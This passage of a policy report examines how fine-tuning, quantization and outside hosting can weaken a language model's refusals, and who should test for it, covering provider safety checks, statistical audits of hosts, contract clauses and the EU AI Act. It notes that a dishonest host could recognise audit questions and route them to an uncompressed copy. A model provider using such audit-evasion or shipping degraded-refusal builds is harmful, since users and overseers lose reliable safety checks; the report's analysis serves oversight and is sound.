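The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. The two largest rises are probably false alarms. Both were in Qwen models that had learned to answer with a single letter. These models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The other nine rises were between 0.2 and 7.8 percentage points.

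The choice of test can even reverse the result. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and type of data. A customer who finds no decline on one public test may therefore still have a model that is less safe on other requests.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether the fine-tuned model's answers are still coherent and adapting the safety questions to the format it has learned. For example, the hospital might send its model standard harmful requests and also ask it to write letters that recommend dangerous doses.

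The researchers also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a trained adapter to preserve safety. On the science questions with reasoning, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.2 1B was about nine percentage points less accurate than the version trained with ordinary LoRA. Qwen3 8B became less accurate and less safe on the same task. A customer can't assume that a method meant to preserve safety will work on its own model.

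These studies all tested small models in English. They show that fine-tuning on harmless data can seriously damage a model's safety but often doesn't, and that nobody can reliably predict the outcome from the data alone. It is therefore worth testing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, even though many builds would pass.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

The hospital uses the developer's fine-tuning service, so it uploads its letters and gets access to a trained model that stays on the developer's servers. If it had downloaded the weights instead, it could have trained them on its own computers without telling anyone, and the developer would have had much less control.

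| | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the fine-tuned model | The service | The customer |
| Can the developer screen the training data? | Yes | No |
| Can the developer test the result before use? | Yes | Only if the customer sends it |
| Who learns that a test has failed? | The service and the customer | Whoever ran the test |
| Can the developer switch the model off? | Yes | No |
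| Can the customer keep one fixed version? | Only while the service offers it | Yes |

#### What the services check

Microsoft runs two checks on models that customers fine-tune through its Azure service, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, it screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds too much harmful content, the job fails. After training, but before the customer can deploy the model, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. If the model fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing for the training run.

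OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models before deployment. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that each category of harm has its own pass threshold and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail. The customer can see which categories failed. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model is appropriate for their use.

Such measures may work. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, unlike the open models the researchers fine-tuned themselves. A test that only blocks unsafe models wouldn't make a model safer, so OpenAI probably also intervened during training or when the model answered. OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the protection would hold for other fine-tuning data.

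But a fixed threshold can miss a large decline. Suppose a service requires a model to refuse at least 90 per cent of harmful requests. If the original refuses 98 per cent and the hospital's version refuses 91, the hospital's version passes, although it answers nine harmful requests in 100 instead of two. Comparing it with the approved model would reveal the decline.

Qi and colleagues found that malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the areas where harmless fine-tuning weakened safety most. Microsoft's four categories cover none of these areas, nor do they cover bad medical advice.

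Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", and doesn't store the training data for these checks. This protects the privacy of the hospital's patients, but nobody can later look up how close the model came to failing. The checks also happen before deployment, so they can't cover later compression to 4 bits or a new cache format.

The tests can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety checks even though it was trained with the same data, settings and seed as one that had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining what was wrong with it. Forum complaints can't show how common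 such errors are, but customers don't know what to fix if they can't tell whether a rejection is a mistake.

#### When a service closes

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which customers could use to test models, to close on 30 November 2026, and directs them to Promptfoo instead.

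Microsoft has invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to its service, where they could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A customer who accepts gets a new fine-tuned model, which a different company checks in different ways, even if the data and the original model's name stay the same. The old test results also don't apply if a customer retrains on a newer model.

### What the terms assign

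Model developers who publish their weights generally leave testing to whoever uses them. ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing* quotes a sentence from the model card for Meta's Llama 4, which says developers "should" perform "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deploying anything built on the model. The sentence doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so a customer who asked the model ten questions could claim to have followed it.

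This advice is sensible because Meta can't test applications it has never seen. But it doesn't include Meta's own test questions or information about which refusals are most fragile. It also reaches only people who read the card, which users of derived models may never see.

Licences and usage policies mostly concern what people do with a model. A licence that prohibits fraud forbids the hospital to commit it, but doesn't require the hospital to check whether fine-tuning has made the model more willing to help others commit it. Enforcing such terms can also make a customer's safety tests less complete. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, which its terms prohibit. The cause was almost certainly ten test questions about political persuasion. The researchers dropped those questions and continued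 with the other 430.

Cloud companies often publish "shared responsibility" tables that divide security work between the provider and the customer. Such a table could assign the refusal test for a fine-tuned model, but only if it names that test. An entry such as "customer: responsible use of the model" would let each side assume the other had run the test.

### What downstream developers do

Terms that leave testing to customers work only if customers do the testing. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 more and classified 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents.

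Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described some testing for safety, but its depth varied widely. One picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Others used an AI judge, or combined automatic scoring with human review. In the survey, where 1 meant never and 4 meant a critical priority, testing averaged 3.07, keeping documentation 2.93 and collecting users' feedback on safety 2.86. When the concern was the model's behaviour, 16 per cent gave testing a low priority. The survey measured how often people tested, so a respondent who regularly tried a handful of prompts could score as high as one who compared the fine-tuned model with the original.

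Developers paid more attention to their training data. Almost all rated its content as very or extremely important, and over 80 per cent said ensuring its quality was a regular or priority task. They were worried about bias, private information and offensive material. But fine-tuning on data that passes all these checks can still weaken a model's refusals. The hospital could end up with a less safe model even if it removed every patient's name and corrected every error.

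Half of the interviewees relied on their model suppliers to follow good safety practice. Only five said they looked into a model's safety information before choosing it. One mentioned disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. If Meta expects its customers to test and those customers rely on Meta's reputation, both may believe somebody has checked the finished model.

Many developers also lacked the means to do better. In the survey, 84 per cent agreed that poor documentation was a challenge, and 85 per cent agreed that missing benchmarks and measures were. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough", one interviewee said. Another worked for a small company with a small budget.

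Gao and colleagues found 13 of their original 18 interviewees by contacting 667 Hugging Face users, and recruited the other five from their own network. People who agree to talk about safety for an hour may care more about it than most, so typical practice could be worse. But only about a tenth of the survey respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause death or serious damage, and a hospital may well be more careful than most respondents. About a third of the incident reports involved harmful, biased or inappropriate output, but such reports seldom include details of how the model was trained, so it is unclear how often fine-tuning is to blame.

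### What a contract could add

A contract can assign work that a model card only recommends. The hospital and the developer could agree on these clauses:

| Clause | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The developer announces changes to the weights, number of bits, cache, filters or system prompt before they take effect, with the new build's hash | A service that changes weekly would send too many notices unless the clause lists which changes count |
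| Test duties | The developer compares refusals before and after fine-tuning; the hospital tests medical questions and letters | Both must agree in advance on the largest acceptable decline |
| Access to the original tests | The hospital gets results by category and language, and can have the same tests run on its build | If the questions leak, somebody could train a model to pass them |
| Permission to test | The hospital may send harmful requests from a registered account | The developer must still notice real misuse of that account |
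| Indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) | Each side pays for harm caused by changes it made without notice or testing | Proving which change caused the harm |

Some of this would be easy for a hosted service. The developer already has the hospital's model, the original and the test questions on its own servers, so it could run the comparison without showing the questions to anyone. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, at least six months for generally available ones, but that promise wouldn't cover compressing a model from 16 to 4 bits under the same name.

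Indemnity is of limited use because it pays only after the harm and depends on knowing the cause. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of compression, the two sides would need results for the original and the hospital's version, each at 16 and 4 bits. Suppose the original refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests. Compression alone reduces this to 94 per cent and fine-tuning alone to 92, but both together reduce it to 85. The separate effects account for only four of the ten percentage points lost. Neither change alone explains the other six, so a clause that makes each side pay for its own change doesn't settle who pays for them. It would be simpler to put that risk on the side that decides which build finally runs, here the developer's service.

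The hospital probably can't get all these clauses by itself, but a group of hospitals or a national health service would have more influence. A hospital that downloads the weights usually has nobody to negotiate with. A hospital that pays a contractor to do the fine-tuning can still require the contractor to test the result.

### Who should test the fine-tuned model

One argument for making customers responsible is that the hospital decided to change the model, chose the data and benefits from the result. It also knows how its doctors will use the model, and the studies suggest that the developer can't predict how fine-tuning on a particular dataset will affect it. If developers were responsible for every modification, they might stop offering fine-tuning or publishing weights, and small organizations would lose a cheap way to adapt a model.

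One argument for making the developer responsible is that it knows the model's weak points and has access to the original tests. It can also spread the cost of testing across its customers. If 1,000 customers each build their own refusal test, they do the same work 1,000 times, and most will do it less well than the developer. A developer that sells fine-tuning also profits from a change that its own researchers know can weaken safety.

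The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model than people assume. It recommends that policymakers focus on how people use models and on sharing information, rather than on whether the weights are public. The brief is right about the risk of accidental damage, which can occur in either case. It is less convincing about responsibility, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can test and withdraw the fine-tuned model, while a publisher whose weights have been downloaded cannot.

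For a hosted service, the developer should therefore run the general comparison of refusals and block any build whose refusals have declined too far, while the customer tests its own use. The hospital would still be responsible for giving doctors a model that gives bad advice about medicines, but not for failing to reproduce a test set it has never seen. With downloaded weights, the modifier has to run both kinds of test, since nobody else has the finished model. The developer should then publish results by category, a usable set of test questions and a warning about known weak points. In most cases, this obligation would have to come from a contract or the developer's own policy, because ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute, the threshold at which EU guidance generally starts to treat a modifier as a model's provider.

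## When other companies host the model

An outside host can also change how a model behaves without training it. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the host compressed the weights it had downloaded, and a clinic that buys access may see only the model's name and price. Signatures and hashes are little help to the clinic because the file stays on the host's servers. But the clinic can send questions to the host's copy and compare the answers with the original model's.

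### What a host can change

Lower precision is the most obvious way for a host to save money, but two versions of a model with the same number of bits can store their weights differently. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* deployment guide offers hosts a choice between those weights and a separate version in NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, which runs with an 8-bit cache.

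Hosts also choose the serving engine, the program that loads the weights and generates the answers. In August 2025, Microsoft's Azure service ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on an old version of the vLLM engine. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Microsoft employee who explained that this version ignored the customer's setting for how much the model should reason, so every request got medium effort.

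The engine wraps each message in a prompt template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Mistakes in the template can stop a model from using tools properly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises anyone running the older Kimi K2 to use files with updated templates. A wrong template could plausibly weaken refusals too, since the model learned to refuse in conversations with a particular layout.

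Some hosts limit how much text the model can read or write. The research group Epoch AI tested open models at many hosts, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* names three that cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. A short input limit could affect safety if the software makes room by dropping the oldest text, which may include the safety instructions in the system prompt.

Finally, a host may run the exact weights without the developer's filters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's services.

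### Comparing the host's answers with the original's

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for outsiders. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the host and to a copy of the original weights, then calculates the distance between the two sets of answers:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,h)]$$

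MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Here $p$ and $p'$ are two of the original model's answers to the same prompt, $h$ and $h'$ are two of the host's, and $k$ is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose two answers from the original model match at 20 per cent of positions on average, as do two from the host, but an answer from the original and one from the host match at only 15 per cent. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.10. If the host ran the same model, an answer from the original and one from the host would also match at about 20 per cent, and the distance would be close to zero.

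The distance is rarely zero, because a model words its answers differently each time. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it each time. If the original distance is larger than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the host's answers come from a different distribution, with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models a median of 77.4 per cent of the time.

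In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions. They flagged eleven: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

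Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could alter a model's answers. One of them, Together.ai, said it used quantization, and its models passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, as the paper declares.) Quantization therefore doesn't always change a model enough for this test to detect the difference.

The test didn't measure safety. Its prompts were Wikipedia passages to continue, coding tasks and ordinary instructions, so the result doesn't show whether a host's model would refuse as many harmful requests as the original. An auditor could test that by sending harmful requests and replacing $k$ with a measure of whether both answers are refusals. The test would then compare refusal rates, much as a developer would when checking its own 4-bit build.

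#### What later audits found

Later tests need fewer answers from the host or detect subtler changes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the host and ranks it against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, compared DeepSeek's official service with six other hosts of the same model. The researchers sent each service the same 12 short prompts 50 times, asking for one-token answers, and measured how far the frequency of each answer differed from the official frequency. They found no detectable difference for DeepSeek's own service, but they did for all six other hosts, with distances from 0.12 to 0.57, where zero means identical.

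This doesn't show that six hosts cheated, because, as Wu and colleagues stress, text alone can't reveal which part of a service changed or whether anyone intended the change. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest hosts choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving engine, usually without documenting them. The differences may not matter much for quality, since the distances had little detectable relationship with scores on a set of hard science questions. A failed test is a good reason to ask the host what it changed.

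A host can also pass an audit while serving a compressed model. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether an auditor can detect quantization depends on the model and the questions. A host may also run several copies and compress only some of them, so the auditor may happen to reach an uncompressed one. A dishonest host could recognize the test questions and send them to an uncompressed copy.

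### How developers check hosts

#### Moonshot and Kimi

Moonshot AI tests other companies' copies of its models because badly run copies damage the models' reputation. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests in which the model can call tools, such as a search engine. It measures how often the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service, and how many of those calls are correctly formatted. The table shows the share of correctly formatted calls on 15 November 2025 for two versions of the model, including results for the vLLM and SGLang engines, which Moonshot also tested.

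| Host or engine | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM (engine) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang (engine) | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host's score on one model poorly predicted its score on the other. The weakest hosts on K2 0905 did about as well as the two freely available engines, which suggests that many of their errors came from the software rather than cost-cutting. Moonshot advises hosts to use newer versions of the software and to force the model's tool calls into the right format.

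The comparison of when models call tools is the closest to a safety check. Chutes' copy of K2 Thinking called a tool 3,657 times, while Moonshot's service called one 1,958 times. A model that acts when it should only answer could do damage if its tools can send emails or delete files.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader successor alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd scores arose because hosts and users had chosen the wrong settings, such as temperature. The new version checks those settings first, then tests reading text in images, answering visual questions, competition maths, tool calls and programming. The long maths answers can expose cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers use the models, and has promised a public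 leaderboard.

#### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI published a guide to checking gpt-oss services in August 2025, six days after its first guides to running the models. It also added a compatibility test to the models' public code. Willison says the test helps hosts check details such as their tool-calling templates.

By then, independent testers had found large differences between hosts. On a maths competition, most copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3 per cent, but Azure's scored 80 per cent and one from CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models, scored 36.7 per cent. By 20 August, Microsoft had fixed its engine, and Azure and Groq had reached 93.3 per cent. Amazon's score had fallen from 83.3 to 80 per cent.

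Hosts sometimes find faults that the developer missed. Fireworks AI fixed a bug in the software that converts text into tokens for gpt-oss and shared the fix. The company believes OpenAI had under-reported the model's tool-calling scores by 5 to 10 per cent, so even a developer's reference results may need correcting.

#### Marketplaces and independent testers

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many competing hosts. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) writes on the company's behalf that it doesn't believe any of its hosts ever intentionally compromised a model's quality. OpenRouter planned to share test results privately with hosts and remove any host whose results fell outside an acceptable range until it had fixed the problem.

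In March 2026, OpenRouter began ranking hosts automatically by speed, tool-call errors and two benchmarks. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that tool-call errors for two GLM models fell from about 8 per cent to nearly 1 per cent when OpenRouter sent fewer requests to low-ranked hosts. OpenRouter had seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls, and more often attributed errors to the software that interprets the calls.

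Epoch AI found that hosts ran newer models noticeably worse than established ones. On difficult science questions, GLM-4.6 scored about 80 per cent at the best hosts and below 40 per cent at the worst, according to The Decoder. But Epoch AI counted server errors as wrong answers, so part of that gap comes from overloaded servers rather than a worse model.

#### The missing refusal test

These programmes test accuracy, speed, settings and tool use. None of them lists refusals of harmful requests as a measure. OpenRouter's finding about quantization concerns tool calls, so it provides little evidence about how quantization affects refusals.

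Moonshot could add a refusal test with little extra work, since it already sends identical requests to its own service and to every host. A set of 4,000 harmful requests would be enough to detect a fall of one percentage point in the refusal rate if Moonshot's copy and the host's disagreed on only about 3 per cent of them. Moonshot would have to run its own model without filters for this comparison, or it would count requests blocked by the filters as refusals by the model. It publishes only half of its tool-call questions, and it could keep half of the harmful requests private too.

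### What hosts disclose about precision

Disclosure of numerical precision is still patchy. DeepInfra, itself a host, compared nine services for Kimi K2.6 but gave a precision for only three, listing itself and Together.ai at 4 bits and SiliconFlow at 8. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis also labelled DeepInfra's service as 4-bit and GMI's as 8-bit, but showed no precision beside the names of Baseten, CoreWeave or Fireworks.

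Even an accurate precision label can mislead a buyer who doesn't know how the developer released the model. Moonshot published K2.6 at 4 bits, so a host that labels it 8-bit has converted the weights, even though 8 bits is more than Moonshot used. A host with no label may be running Moonshot's original file. A buyer needs to know whether the host changed the published weights and, if so, how it tested the result.

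OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lets customers filter hosts by precision, but "unknown" is a permitted value and there is no separate entry for the cache. Unless the customer sets a filter, OpenRouter considers all available hosts. It picks one at random, favouring those with the best combination of price, speed and reliability, and may send a failed request to another. The clinic could therefore test one build and have another answer its patients' questions.

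### Who answers for the difference

The table sets out a reasonable division of responsibility for an open-weight model.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, prompt template and instructions | Correct instructions, and refusal results that hosts can use for comparison |
| Host | Precision, engine, settings and filters | Testing the build it sells and disclosing what it changed |
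| Marketplace | Which host gets each request | Accurate labels, and withholding requests from builds that fail a safety test |
| Business that buys access | The choice of host and its own safeguards | Testing its own use, and fixing the host and precision it tested |

Whoever changes a model should test it, as with a customer who fine-tunes downloaded weights, so the host should be responsible for most of the difference between its copy and the original. Many hosts would object that they didn't create the model and that some faults come from the inference engine or the developer's chat template. This is a fair defence against a charge of deception, but a host that finds its copy refuses fewer requests than the original can still decline to offer it, whoever caused the fault.

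Hosts have a stronger objection to testing if the developer publishes no refusal results, because they would have to run the original model themselves to learn what results are normal. Willison observes that developers tend to release weights with only loose instructions for running them on one platform. A developer that wants others to host its model safely should give them the same help with refusals that Moonshot gives with tool calls.

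Unlike the developer, OpenRouter can stop sending requests to a bad build within minutes. It currently keeps sending a small share to hosts that are far behind, so that it notices when they improve. This is reasonable when a host is slow, but risky when its copy of the model refuses too few harmful requests. If one request in ten went to a copy that refused half of all harmful requests, and the rest went to copies that refused 95 per cent, a test through the marketplace would show an overall refusal rate of 90.5 per cent. Someone would have to test each host separately to find the bad copy.

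The clinic has the least information, but it can still take some precautions. On OpenRouter, it can name a single host, require a particular precision and turn off automatic switching to other hosts, though more of its requests will then fail. It can then test that service with its own questions. If enough buyers also excluded hosts that list their precision as "unknown", those hosts would have a commercial reason to disclose it.

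## What the law asks of developers and modifiers

Buyers pressure a host only if they think to ask what it has changed. A legal duty to test would apply regardless, but current law rarely imposes one. In the European Union, a developer that compresses its own model keeps its duties for the compressed version, but an outside host that compresses the same model almost never takes on any. California lets each large developer decide which changes to its models trigger legal duties.

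### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. Most duties for a model fall on its provider, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't settle who must comply when somebody else modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission tried to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

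The Commission reads "model" broadly when a provider changes its own model. Developers make models through repeated steps such as distillation, quantization and merging weights, and it is hard to tell when a changed model becomes a new one. Under paragraph 23, a model's life therefore starts with its main pre-training run and includes everything its provider does to it later, even after release. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the serving team's 4-bit build is legally the same model as the approved 16-bit one.

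This stops a developer from avoiding its duties by compressing a model and calling the result something new, but it doesn't settle whether the old test results still hold. The provider must keep its technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date throughout the model's life. That is a reason to test the 4-bit build, but a developer could argue that it has already evaluated "the model". Providers that release a model free of charge under a genuinely open licence are exempt from this documentation duty, unless the model is among the most capable.

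An outside modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicator for such a change is computing power. The modification has to use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

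$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. If the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, and the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.

An outside host might quantize the model using 128 calibration texts of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. Calibration only runs the text forward through the model, so it takes about two operations per weight per token, instead of the six needed for training. The table compares this with a customer who fine-tunes the downloaded weights with three passes over 50,000 letters of 500 tokens each.

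| Change by an outsider | Tokens processed | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with calibration texts | 262,144 | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | About 1 in 57 million |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 letters | 75 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | About 1 in 67,000 |
| Further training on a huge new dataset | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | The whole threshold |

The quantization program's own calculations add to the figure in the first row, but even a thousandfold increase would leave it below the threshold. Compression by an outsider therefore cannot trigger the one-third rule, even if it removes every refusal. Reaching the threshold with letters would take ten billion of them.

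If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³ operations for most models, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For a model like the one in the example, that is about 63 times lower, but quantization would still use nearly a million times less compute than the threshold.

The Commission had good reasons to choose compute. Modifiers can usually estimate it, and training a model on that much new data very probably changes what it can do. The Commission also wanted to spare most people who adapt models the paperwork, and it expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present. But compute indicates how much someone has taught a model and is a poor guide to how much of its safety training remains. Company frameworks that are triggered only when a model becomes more capable have the same weakness.

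In principle, the rule leaves room for exceptions, because the compute threshold is only "indicative" and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The European Commission could argue that a host caused such a change by removing the refusals from a very dangerous model, however little compute it used. But a host could reasonably rely on the Commission's FAQ, in which it tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" above the one-third compute threshold.

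A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including safety evaluations.

The hospital's version is harder to classify. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that it may matter who controls the weights, for example when a model is fine-tuned through a provider's programming interface. The hospital never holds the weights, so the Commission could treat its version as the developer's own modification. The developer would then have duties for three of the four versions, and nobody would have duties for the host's copy.

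### What the Code of Practice adds

The documentation duties don't require anyone to test refusals. Duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model is below that threshold, but training it on 24 trillion tokens would have put it just above. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

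Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Under the Code, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment must cover all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version that people use widely. Once the 4-bit build serves every customer, it is a widely used version, so assessing only the 16-bit model would not be enough. The provider must also describe each version on the market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how the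 versions differ in risk and safeguards.

A provider must complete a full new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The trigger therefore covers more than capability, though someone must still measure the change. Providers must also choose when to run lighter tests, and the Code suggests basing these points on factors such as elapsed time, training compute or user access. It doesn't mention compression, but a provider could add it.

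#### Responsibility inside the company

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and suggests who should hold each one. A company that follows the suggestions can generally presume it has met this requirement. The last column of the table applies the suggestions to the 4-bit build, which the Code doesn't discuss.

| Responsibility | Whom the Code suggests | Possible task for the 4-bit build |
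|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Make sure that the company has a working procedure for compressed builds |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, with operational managers below them | The head of serving manages the build's risks |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | The safety team, reporting to this executive, tests the build |
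| Assurance | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside auditors where appropriate | Check that the build in use is the one that passed |

This would give someone a duty to deal with the risk and someone else enough independence to challenge the decision. A company could still leave out the serving team, because the Code assigns ownership to people who run activities that may create systemic risk, citing research and product development as examples. If a company treats serving as infrastructure, nobody may own the risk from a compressed build.

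The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) gives companies a detailed checklist for this part of the Code, which it finds most in need of clarification. The Code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The safety team in the example mainly lacks information.

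#### Whether a quantized build is "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces a provider's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The provider can then skip getting independent outside evaluations, updating its report every six months and publishing a summary. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access for monitoring the model after release.

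In these comparisons, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version, so a developer could compare its 4-bit build with the approved 16-bit version. The approved 16-bit version can serve as the reference if it has passed a full assessment, the AI Office has received the report, the developer knows enough about the model, and there is no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

The table applies the three conditions to the earlier example of a dangerous model whose refusal rate falls from 98 to 94 per cent when it is compressed to 4 bits, assuming the model has systemic risk.

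| Condition for each systemic risk | Does the 4-bit build meet it? |
|---|---|
| The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm | Probably, since the same people could misuse the same knowledge |
| Scores on light tests of general and dangerous capabilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk | Almost certainly, since compression rarely improves these scores |
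| No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased | Probably not, since the build answers three times as many dangerous requests |

The third condition is the one that matters for compression. The Code lists training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation, so a lower refusal rate is a difference in safety mitigations. The developer could argue that the increase in risk is immaterial because its monitor catches most of the extra answers, but it would need to test the monitor on the 4-bit build's answers to support this.

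A quantized build should qualify only if the developer has measured its refusals and found no material decline. A developer that never compared the two builds could rely on the word "known" and argue that it knows of no difference, but that argument would be weak. The developer has to explain to the AI Office how it meets each condition, allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty, and consider other reasonable grounds for concern, such as the published research on compression.

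Even then, the test covers only systemic risks, so a version of the model could become much more likely to help with ordinary fraud and still count as "similarly safe" under the Code.

### Modified high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend more on what a change does. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI in some medical devices. Before selling one, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

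According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a program that drafts patient letters may well not be high-risk, but a hospital that turned it into a tool for recommending treatments could become the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much computing power the change took.

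*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The paper lists kinds of change that might affect compliance, including fine-tuning, distillation and changes to filters or safety thresholds. Quantization isn't on the list, but it could clearly have similar effects. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to.

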